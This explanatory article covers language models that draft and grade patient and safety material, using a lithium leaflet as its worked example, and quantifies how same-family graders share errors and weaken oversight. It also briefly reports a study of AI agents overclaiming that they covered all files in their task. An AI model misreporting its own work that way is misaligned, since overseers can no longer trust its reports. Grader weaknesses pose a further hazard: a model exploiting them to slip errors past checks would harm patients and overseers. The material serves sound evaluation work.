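# Health and safety material written and checked by the same AI model family

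## How a language model writes and checks health material

A large language model is a program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text on request. Organisations use these models to draft patient leaflets, advice for families and safety instructions. The drafts then have to be checked, and in a growing number of projects a language model does this too, often the same model that wrote the text or another from the same family.

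The writer model drafts the text, and the grader model scores or approves it. Research papers call this use of a grader "LLM-as-a-judge". The same model can do both jobs, with one instruction to write and a later one to assess, or the writer and grader can be different models from the same family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model, and their product names may differ. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 as one family because they share the origin of their training data and the later training that shapes their behaviour, even though only some of them reason at length before answering.

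A grader usually works from a rubric: a list of criteria for the text, often phrased so that the answer is yes or no.

Some of this material is psychoeducation, which helps people understand and manage a mental health condition or its treatment. The review *Rehabilitation Interventions to Promote Recovery from Schizophrenia* quotes a standard definition, "systematic, structured, didactic information on the illness and its treatment", and adds that good psychoeducation also enables people to act. Health professionals traditionally design and lead it for patients or their relatives. It can also be purely written, like the self-guided reading material on fatigue in the trial *Real world observation of fatigue in multiple sclerosis*.

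Health and safety material also includes workplace and emergency instructions. In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) had models write advice for chemical accidents under six headings, including protective clothing, spills and first aid. In one example, an ammonia gas leak, the responder may need to clear people to a distance of 330 feet. That distance is a safety-critical statement, meaning one whose absence or error could lead a reader to serious harm. A missing statement is harder to notice than a wrong one, because a checker reads what is on the page.

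### A leaflet for people starting lithium

Lithium, a mood stabiliser that doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder, mania and some severe depression, is a good test case. The kidneys clear it from the blood, and the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is small. The *Lithium Therapy Patient Information Booklet* from Ireland's public health service, the HSE, gives a target blood level of 0.4 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, depending on age and illness. It also warns that a few people with too much lithium in their blood feel nothing at first.

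*Lithium monitoring and toxicity management*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, cites a 2019/2020 audit of 21,883 lithium patients in which 34% did not know the signs of toxicity and 29% did not know how to prevent it. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, in *Supporting lithium safety across the system*, wants every patient to receive an alert card, an information book and a monitoring book when a clinician prescribes the drug.

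Suppose a clinic wants a short leaflet for people starting lithium and for their families. It includes families because confusion and drowsiness are among the signs of toxicity, so a relative may notice them before the patient does. The leaflet needs at least six safety-critical statements. Those below come from the HSE booklet, with additions from the British NHS page *Common questions about lithium*.

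| Subject | What the leaflet must include |
|---|---|
| Blood tests | A lithium level about a week after starting, then weekly until the level is right, then every 3 to 6 months, with the sample about 12 hours after the last dose. Another test about a week after a dose change or a new medicine that may interact. Kidney, thyroid and calcium tests every six months. |
| Signs of toxicity | Severe shaking, vomiting or persistent diarrhoea, muscle weakness or twitching, unsteadiness, slurred speech, blurred vision, confusion, unusual sleepiness. These need urgent medical help. |
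| Dehydration | Heat, sickness, diarrhoea and too much alcohol can push the lithium level up. Drink plenty of water, and consult a doctor immediately if diarrhoea lasts more than a day or two. |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Avoid over-the-counter ibuprofen and aspirin, which can change the lithium level. Take paracetamol instead. |
| Pregnancy | Lithium can harm an unborn baby. Plan a pregnancy with a doctor; after an unexpected one, talk to a doctor immediately and do not stop the drug suddenly. |
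| Stopping suddenly | Do not, even when feeling better, because the original symptoms are likely to return. A doctor reduces the dose over weeks or months. |

Two of these rows conflict. The NHS tells patients not to stop lithium suddenly, even if they think the dose is too high, but it tells anyone with signs of toxicity to stop straight away and call 999 or go to A&E. A leaflet that includes the general rule but omits the exception could lead a reader with lithium poisoning to keep taking the tablets, even though every sentence in it would look correct on its own.

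The official sources also differ in places. For the same symptoms, HSE advises readers to talk to their doctor straight away, which is less drastic than an emergency call. HSE also says to avoid painkillers, while NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells people who already take ibuprofen, aspirin, celecoxib or diclofenac to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before starting lithium. Whoever runs the process has to settle these differences before grading starts, because otherwise the grader will settle them without anyone seeing.

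### From brief to release

In a self-verification loop a model drafts, the same model or family grades, and the draft goes through revision until it passes.

The process begins with a brief, usually written by a person. For the clinic, this might be "two pages in plain English for adults starting lithium and the people they live with". The brief may also include source documents, such as the HSE booklet, from which the writer model can take the blood test schedule. If the brief contains only the topic, the model has to rely on what it learned in training for the schedule.

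The writer model then produces a draft, typically within a minute. The prose tends to be fluent whether or not the figures are right, so a reader cannot judge the facts by how well the draft is written.

The grader then receives a new request containing the draft, the rubric and an instruction on how to answer. It returns scores or yes/no answers, usually with a reason for each, and a simple program compares them with a pass mark. Unless the organisation supplies reference material at this step, the grader can rely only on the draft and its own training.

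If the draft fails, the software sends the grader's comments to the writer model, which produces a new version for the grader to check. This repeats until a version passes or the software reaches a limit on rounds. The writer model revises in response to the comments, so nothing directs it to faults the grader missed.

Release is the last step. A passing draft may go to clinical review, where a qualified health professional reads and approves it, or straight to the public. In the second case, it is possible that no person has read the leaflet.

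*Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026) describes a fuller version of this loop, in which the grader splits a draft into claims that it can check one at a time. For example, it splits "Treat nausea with dimenhydrinate" into one claim about when the drug is suitable and another about when it is not. For each claim, the system searches the organisation's own written procedures, records which passage supports it, and lists missing facts such as the patient's age or allergies. It then follows fixed rules to finalise the draft, search again, revise with the new evidence, or stop and ask a human. The designers treat the grader as a tool for producing "auditable diagnostics", not as a verifier of truth. This limit is sensible because the system asks a human only when the grader has registered that something is missing or in conflict.

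### Three ways to grade

Graders work in three formats:

- Comparing two texts: "Which leaflet explains the signs of lithium toxicity more clearly, A or B?" Answer: B.
- Giving a score: "Rate the accuracy of this leaflet from 1 to 5." Answer: 4.
- Answering yes/no criteria: "Does the leaflet advise against ibuprofen?" Answer: no.

Comparing drafts in pairs suits qualities that are hard to score, such as clarity or warmth, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend it for those. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten drafts make 45 pairs. Each comparison also shows only which of two texts is better, and both may lack the warning about painkillers.

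A single score is quick to produce and easy to track over time. Surana and colleagues used a coarse one. GPT-4-Turbo compared each piece of emergency advice with the official US guidebook and marked it incorrect (0), partially correct (0.5) or perfect (1). Some of the advice came from GPT-4o, a model in the same family as the grader, but the grader had the guidebook to check against. Without a reference text, a 4 out of 5 for the lithium leaflet could reflect a clumsy sentence or a missing emergency instruction.

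Yes/no criteria show which item failed, but they can miss omissions. A leaflet that leaves out the exception for toxicity can still get a truthful yes to "Does the leaflet warn against stopping suddenly?", and subjects missing from the list aren't checked at all.

### HealthBench, a large rubric in use

The best-known example of yes/no grading in health is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries to test language models. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench* article. The model under test writes the next reply, and a grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

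The *HealthBench* page of Inspect Evals, a library of model tests from the UK government, gives one example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, and that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. A response gains points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing her fear of needles (6) and referring her to her healthcare provider about the dose (4). It loses points for inventing clinical information (8) and for an overly complex explanation (2). The score is the points earned divided by 22, the maximum.

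Under this scoring, a reply that meets every criterion except the monitoring instructions gets 15 out of 22, or 0.68. A reply that leaves out only the reassurance about needles gets 16 out of 22, or 0.73. Omitting the safety instructions therefore lowers the score by only one point more than omitting the reassurance. A total like this is reasonable for ranking models across thousands of conversations, but it is a poor way to decide whether a single leaflet is fit to release, unless some criteria are compulsory whatever the total.

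In the Inspect Evals version, the grader receives the conversation, one criterion and an instruction on the form of its answer, but no textbook or guideline. This is repeated for each criterion, perhaps 10 to 20 times per conversation. The criterion on monitoring requires a reply to include instructions, so a reply with a wrong instruction could meet it. The criterion on invented information does concern truth, which the grader has to judge from what it learned in training.

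Physicians chose HealthBench's criteria, so a gap in a model's medical knowledge cannot remove a criterion from the rubric. Many in-house loops will lack this protection, and the clinic's would too if a model from the writer model's family drafted the lithium rubric. The grader in OpenAI's original work was GPT-4.1, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *HealthBench*, and OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians. Several of the models it graded, including GPT-4o and o3, came from its own family.

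### How common model grading has become

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases for health studies that used a language model as a grader and found 134. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Most dealt with clinical decisions, medical records or medical questions. Seventeen concerned patient education and communication, the category closest to a leaflet, and another 18 concerned mental and behavioural health. These are research projects, so the count does not measure how many hospitals or employers use language models as graders day to day. Li, Akhtar and colleagues, who included 49 studies under their own criteria, found only one system in production.

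Using a model to check health material is attractive because expert review is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures mostly count overlapping words, which is a poor test of whether advice is medically correct. One run over the full HealthBench set needs at least 48,562 yes/no decisions. A physician making one a minute would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, and would have to start again with every new model. Clinics have a similar problem when they have a lot of material to check, such as 300 leaflets in eight languages that all need updating when a guideline changes.

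In the larger of these reviews, OpenAI models served as graders in 90 of the 134 studies. In the smaller one, GPT models were the only grader family in 27 of the 49 studies. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human expert, and only two tested for self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate text from its own model family higher than other graders do. Li, Li and colleagues found that only six of the 134 studies had the grader retrieve outside evidence, such as guidelines or drug references, before judging. That count understates how often graders had something to check against, because other studies supplied a reference text directly, as Surana and colleagues did.

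Suppose one model family handles every step of producing the clinic's leaflet. The brief does not mention painkillers, and the draft suggests ibuprofen for headaches because the writer model misses the interaction with lithium. The rubric, written by a sibling model, includes the line "Is the advice on everyday medicines accurate?", and the grader, which has the same gap, marks the draft as accurate. The leaflet passes in the first round with a high mark and no comments or revisions. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that this is the characteristic danger of grading within a family, since the usual measures of agreement cannot tell accurate grading from "shared ignorance". They infer this from the common training data and do not estimate how often it happens, which would have to be measured. The clinic's more immediate problem is to find what in the loop, if anything, would reveal a false belief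 or gap that the writer and grader share.

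## Errors found in generated health and safety material

A check on the lithium leaflet has to cover seven types of error. A careful reader can spot some of them from the page alone, but can find the others only with the right document.

| Error | Example in the lithium leaflet | What a checker needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | Blood tests "every 3 to 6 months" on page one, "once a year" on page two | The page alone |
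| Advice beyond the text's role | "If your level is above 1.0, halve your next dose" | The page, and a note of what the leaflet is for |
| False statement | "Ibuprofen is a safe choice for headaches" | Knowledge of medicine |
| Wrong threshold for urgent help | "If your speech becomes slurred, mention it at your next blood test" | Knowledge of medicine |
| Invented detail or source | A helpline number that belongs to nobody, or a guideline that does not exist | A current source to look it up in |
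| Outdated guidance | A test interval that the health service has since changed | A current source |
| Omission | Nothing about painkillers | A list of what the leaflet should contain |

The error types partly overlap. For example, a draft that gives the rule against stopping lithium suddenly but leaves out the exception for a reader with signs of toxicity has an omission. If the draft gives both on different pages without connecting them, it has a contradiction, and a frightened relative has to work out which instruction applies.

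Thresholds for urgent help are also hard to check because medical knowledge doesn't always settle where they should be. Any doctor would object to leaving slurred speech until the next blood test. But where official sources differ, as HSE and the NHS do here, a grader could reasonably approve either version. A threshold can be too low as well, since a leaflet that sends every reader with a slightly shaky hand to A&E may teach them to ignore the warning.

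Checkers need to look up details because invented ones seem normal. A language model produces likely text, so a phone number it invents has the same form as a real one.

### Why omissions and old guidance are hardest to see

A grader model may notice a false statement more easily than an omission. If a draft leaflet for patients taking lithium includes "ibuprofen is a safe choice for headaches", the grader reads the words "ibuprofen" and "lithium" together. That may be enough for it to recognise the interaction, even if it would have overlooked it when writing. If the draft instead omits the warning about ibuprofen, the grader has to work out what a lithium leaflet should contain, which the writer model has just done with the same training.

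Whether a second model from the same family catches the missing warning depends partly on why the writer model left it out. If the writer model's training covered the interaction and the model dropped the warning to keep the leaflet to two pages, a second model that makes its own list of what the leaflet should contain has a fair chance of noticing. If neither model's training covered the interaction, the second model's list will omit the warning too. The leaflet would look the same either way, so the clinic cannot tell from it which case applies. The clinic can, however, remove warnings on purpose and count how many its grader misses.

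A more capable grader may be no better at catching outdated guidance. Suppose the health service changes the interval between blood tests in March, but both models' training data ends in January. The old interval agrees with everything the models have learned, so even a very capable grader would confidently confirm it. If the change came before the training data ended, years of web pages with the old interval may still outnumber the few with the new one. To catch these errors, the grader needs someone to supply a dated copy of the guidance.

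### Counting false statements and omissions separately

The most detailed count comes from a related task, writing notes of GP consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 set-ups of a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 25 consultation transcripts each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They counted note sentences that the transcript didn't support as hallucinations, and clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. Errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment were classed as "major".

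| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of the omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | About 19 | About 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A check that only tests the sentences in the text would therefore miss the omissions, which were the larger group of serious errors.

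Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, where the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact from the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the note's plan section. This is worrying for leaflets because they consist largely of instructions, and dropping "not" from "do not take ibuprofen" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

The pooled rates combine widely varying results from a single model. Over one series of changes to the instructions, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 61 to none. But when GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier set-up that skipped this step. An error rate therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and a clinic that rewrites its prompt needs to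 measure the rate again.

The best results, including zero major omissions, may not hold up on new consultations because the team compared its prompts on the same small set. Another reason for caution is that all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the earliest of these prompts. Notes that clinicians wrote for comparison had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

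Published hallucination rates vary widely between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Psychoeducation and patient information

A doctor can identify each omission in a consultation note by checking it against the transcript. A leaflet written from a brief that contains only the topic has no such source to check against, and most studies of patient information rely instead on experts' overall impressions.

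In *Large Language Models for Individualized Psychoeducational Tools for Psychosis*, Yilanli, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 20 questions. Clinicians in a programme for people with a first episode of psychosis based the questions on what patients and relatives commonly ask. Two of the paper's authors, both experts, rated the answers. Accuracy averaged 2.88 out of 3 and completeness 0.93 out of 1. Inclusivity, meaning how well an answer suits people of different cultures and circumstances, scored lowest, at 2.30 out of 3.

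The averages are high, but the two experts disagreed on some answers. No answer scored below 2.5 for accuracy, and because both experts gave whole marks, a 2.5 means that one chose "accurate" and the other "partially accurate". The average of 2.88 implies that this happened on five of the 20 answers. The same calculation for completeness gives three answers that one expert considered incomplete. The study does not report what was wrong or missing in these answers. A clinic would need to know, because an answer about antipsychotic medication could lose half a mark for a loose phrase or for a missing warning.

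The two experts, both specialists in psychosis, also rated the text's clarity 2.93 out of 3, although its average US reading grade was 15.6, roughly the level of a third- or fourth-year university student. They are probably poor judges of what a worried parent would find clear.

Karakaya and Demirci (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a source of psychotherapy-related psychoeducation*, assessed AI-generated information on eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a structured psychotherapy for trauma. In December 2025 they put 20 questions, three times each, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 180 answers. Two psychiatrists scored the answers with EQIP, a checklist for patient information that includes whether a text explains a treatment's benefits, sets realistic expectations and identifies its author. The average score was 56 out of 100, with GPT-4o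 at 51, DeepSeek at 57 and Gemini at 60.

EQIP mostly records whether a text has the features of good patient information, so it comes closer to counting omissions than false statements, and a score of 56 does not mean that 44% of the content was wrong. It was also made for printed leaflets. Both psychiatrists gave the same mark to all 180 answers on 12 of its 20 items, which may only show that those items fit chatbot answers badly. The two psychiatrists agreed no better than chance on whether the information was balanced. The paper treats the scores as a comparison between models, which were already old when they were tested.

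A third study shows how much error counts depend on the grader. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries meant for clinicians, despite its title. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote them from symptoms, medicines and measurements that patients had entered in an app. Nineteen staff from a London hospital rated them, mostly favourably. Mistral, a model from a different family, then scored 103 summaries and gave 23 less than full marks for faithfulness to the data.

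The team read all 23 summaries. Some had incorrect dates or values, such as a wrong body weight, and one described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming after the patient had attended it. In others, Claude described a symptom as improving without enough evidence. Some had only broken a formatting rule. The low completeness scores also came mostly from a formatting problem, because the instructions required the patient's name in every sentence and the summaries used it only in the first.

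As a rate of factual errors, 23 out of 103 is too high, but it may also leave out some errors, because the team describes no similar reading of the 80 summaries that Mistral had given full marks for faithfulness. Some of the hospital staff marked summaries down for lacking medication details that Claude had never received, so regrading or revising the summaries within a loop could not have added them. The authors work for Careology, the company that makes the app.

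### Newer models

Newer models still make false statements, at rates that depend on the product. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, tested 11 answers from each of four chatbots on a type of wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. None came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the eight met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice. Eleven answers per chatbot is a very small sample, however, and a chatbot that makes such a statement in one answer out of five would still give 11 answers without one about 9% of the time.

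Models still often invent sources when they supply references from memory. In a 2026 study of information about the skin condition rosacea, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves a reviewer with no sources to check.

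The best figure for how often generated text gives advice beyond its role comes from a review. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies, of which only four concerned patient education. In one of the four, which used questions from an online counselling forum, 7% to 14% of the models' answers contained medical advice that the models had no authority to give. The models' answers were still rated higher overall than those of human therapists, so a high overall rating does not rule out this fault.

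HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports a more alarming and widely circulated result, from an audit in which experts judged 49.6% of chatbot answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots date from February 2025, and Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers designed their questions to push the models towards misinformation. The result is a useful historical record of how those chatbots responded to such questions. It is a poor guide to how many of a clinic's drafts would be faulty, because a brief for a lithium leaflet does not push the model towards misinformation.

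### Workplace and emergency instructions

Evidence on generated safety instructions is thin, and what there is covers either low-risk advice or advice for professionals.

In a low-risk area, *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (2026) compared three sources of advice for people who sit all day at work: a specialised chatbot that searches a curated collection of documents, a general-purpose model called Doubao, and written guidelines. Experts rated the specialised chatbot above Doubao on accuracy, safety and completeness. It also scored higher than the written guidelines on completeness. Its accuracy and safety ratings did not differ significantly from those of the guidelines, though the paper notes that this does not establish that the two are equal. The document collection may explain the advantage over Doubao, but the study did not test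 the chatbot without it.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested six models on a task with much higher stakes, recommending emergency treatment for stroke. Working alone, the models had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. When several model agents worked together, these rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. As in the GP notes, omissions were more common than hallucinations. Choosing a stroke treatment is much harder than summarising a conversation, which probably explains most of the difference from Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%. It is also quite different from writing health and safety material such as a poster about chemical spills.

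The chemical emergency advice that Surana and colleagues tested is closer to such a poster. However, their three-point scale gives the same half mark to advice with a wrong evacuation distance and advice with no distance. An employer who wants to know which of these errors to expect in its own instructions will have to count both in a sample of drafts.

### How often models guess

Many false statements and invented details arise when a model lacks a fact and guesses instead of leaving it out or admitting the gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess wrong in this situation with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that models can decline to answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions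 that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a high effort setting, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cohere's Command A+ had a rate of 14%.

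Google's model family has not always had a low guessing rate. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier member, had a rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The testing firm has since revised the test, so the comparison over time is rough, but the revision alone can't explain a drop from 88% to 11% or less. A clinic that chose its writer model for its low guessing rate would have to check the rate again after every upgrade.

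The rate is also easy to misread because it leaves out how many facts a model can supply correctly. Suppose a leaflet needs 100 facts. If a model can supply 80 of them and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, its draft will have about 12 false statements and 8 marked gaps. If another model can supply only 60 but has a rate of 4%, its draft will have one or two false statements and about 38 marked gaps. The second draft has fewer false statements but is much less complete. Results should be better than in either example when the brief includes source documents.

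An admitted gap helps only if the draft shows it. If the writer model has no reliable test interval for a lithium leaflet, it may leave the interval out, with nothing to show that it is missing. The better prompts in Asgari and colleagues' study told GPT-4 to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked the information. A leaflet with the entry "test interval: unknown" is not fit to print, but someone at the clinic can quickly fill in the interval.

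## Calculating how many errors pass the check

Three numbers give a first estimate of how many faulty texts reach readers:

faulty texts released = number of texts × share that are faulty × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of faulty texts that pass the check. In an invented example, a health service generates 1,000 leaflets, and 80 of them contain a serious error. If the grader misses 20% of the faulty leaflets, the service releases 80 × 0.2 = 16 of them. This assumes that the grader checks each leaflet once and that someone corrects or withdraws the 64 it catches.

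The service can count its leaflets and have clinicians read a sample to find the share that are faulty. The miss rate is harder to measure, and it is easy to underestimate when the writer and grader come from the same model family.

### False beliefs that the writer and grader share

A flat miss rate of 20% assumes that all 80 errors are equally easy to catch. Some will be slips, which a second reading has a good chance of catching. Others come from a false belief, something untrue that the model reliably gives as true, and a grader that shares the belief will pass the error every time.

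Suppose that half of the 80 errors come from beliefs that the grader shares. The grader passes all 40 of those, plus 20% of the other 40, which is 8. The service now releases 48 faulty leaflets, and the true miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%. More generally, if *s* is the share of errors that come from shared beliefs and *m* is the miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

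| Share of errors from shared beliefs | Released if the grader misses 20% of the rest | Released if it misses 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| 25% | 32 | 23 |
| 50% | 48 | 42 |
| 75% | 64 | 61 |

A more careful grader helps a lot in the top row but very little in the bottom row. This difference matters when a service tests its grader with planted errors. If the grader happens to have the correct information about all of them, the test will show 20% of errors passing when the real figure is 60%.

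The largest measurement of how often models share wrong answers comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on the HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

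The rate can be even higher in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot be used directly as *s*. To estimate *s*, a service would also need to know how often the grader is wrong about the facts that the writer gets wrong. If the grader were wrong about half of those facts, *s* would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the grader in the example would release about 35 faulty leaflets.

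Leaflets also differ from exams in how likely two models are to make the same error. An exam question offers a few wrong answers, one of which is often tempting. A model writing freely can be wrong in many ways, so two models are probably less likely to make the same false statement. But two models that both leave out the warning about painkillers will always match, because there is only one way to omit it.

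### Grading from the model's own knowledge

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect grading. They took the most accurate model from each company on Helm and used its answers as the answer key for all the other models. A wrong answer then counted as right whenever the grader had given the same wrong answer. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, some by a wide margin for models from their own company. The graders understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a right answer counted as wrong wherever the grader's answer was wrong. A clinic that uses a weaker model to check a stronger one should therefore expect it to flag some correct sentences as well as miss some errors.

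Using a model's answers as a key is a crude version of grading, because a grader may recognise a sentence as correct even if it would not have produced it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer to real use in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine graders mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without a reference solution. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar its answers were to each grader's.

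Simple agreement is a bad measure of similarity. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore counted only agreement beyond what the two models' accuracy would produce. By this measure, all nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 means no link). In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

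This effect is separate from self-preference, though both may be present in a case like the Qwen one. It also extends to models from other companies that make similar mistakes.

Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, the easy errors disappear, and a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that another good model would also make. If a service upgrades both its writer and its grader, the total number of faulty leaflets can still fall, but the miss rate may not fall along with the error rate.

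### Adding a second grader

The service could require two graders to approve each leaflet. If each grader misses 20% of faulty leaflets and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them, and the service will release about 3 faulty leaflets instead of 16.

When the misses are related, the chance that both graders miss is:

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Here *m* is each grader's miss rate, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses across the faulty leaflets. φ is 0 when the graders miss leaflets independently and 1 when they always miss the same ones. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation.

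| φ | Both graders miss | Faulty leaflets released, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 8.2 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 10.9 |
| 1 | 20% | 16 |

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where it is the average correlation between the errors of nine models. It is a stand-in, because it covers every kind of wrong verdict, while the formula needs only the misses on faulty leaflets. At that value, the second grader misses 51% of the 16 faulty leaflets that the first grader passed, so it still catches about half of them. This miss rate is much higher than its rate across all faulty leaflets, because the ones the first grader passed are mostly the difficult ones.

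In an extreme case, both graders share the beliefs behind half the errors and miss all of those. If their other misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 52% of errors. The service then releases about 42 faulty leaflets with two graders, compared with 48 with one.

Adding a second grader also means rejecting more sound leaflets. If each grader wrongly rejects 10% of the 920 sound leaflets, one grader rejects 92 and two unrelated graders reject about 175. Someone then has to read the rejected leaflets, or the writer model has to revise text that was already correct.

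### Asking the same model again

Some loops run the same grader several times on the same text and take the most common verdict. This removes random variation in the grader's output, but there may be very little to remove. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had not covered all the files in its task. It decided whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. It judged each case eight times with identical input. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

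This consistency is useful in a measuring tool because the leaflet's result will not depend on the day of the test. It also means that seven more runs would change only about 2% of the verdicts, and those changes may not be corrections. A grader that is wrong about ibuprofen will most likely make the same error in all eight runs.

In the formula, φ is likely to be close to 1 for two runs of the same model. If we assume φ is 0.9, the second run reduces the number of faulty leaflets from 16 to about 15. A log that records "8 of 8 approvals" could make the leaflet look much safer than this small reduction justifies.

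### How many independent graders a panel is worth

Larger panels are difficult to work out pair by pair. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys condenses the problem into one number, the effective number of graders:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of graders, and φ is now the average correlation between the errors of all the pairs. Nine graders are equivalent to nine independent graders when φ is 0, and to only one when φ is 1. For values in between, the result cannot exceed 1/φ, however many graders are added, so at 0.39 the limit is about 2.6.

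Kohli measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models would have been equivalent to 1.96.

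The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the nine models had made their errors independently, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. On two further sets of sentences, the best single model was 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel. However, an organisation would need a set of correct answers to know which model was best, so a panel can still be reasonable protection against picking a poor one.

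The unanimous verdicts are more relevant for a leaflet, because a cautious service would release only what every grader approves. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If the graders had been independent, about 0.02% of these unanimous labels would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split votes, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of pairs.

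Kohli tried several ways to make the graders less alike. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random) left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94.

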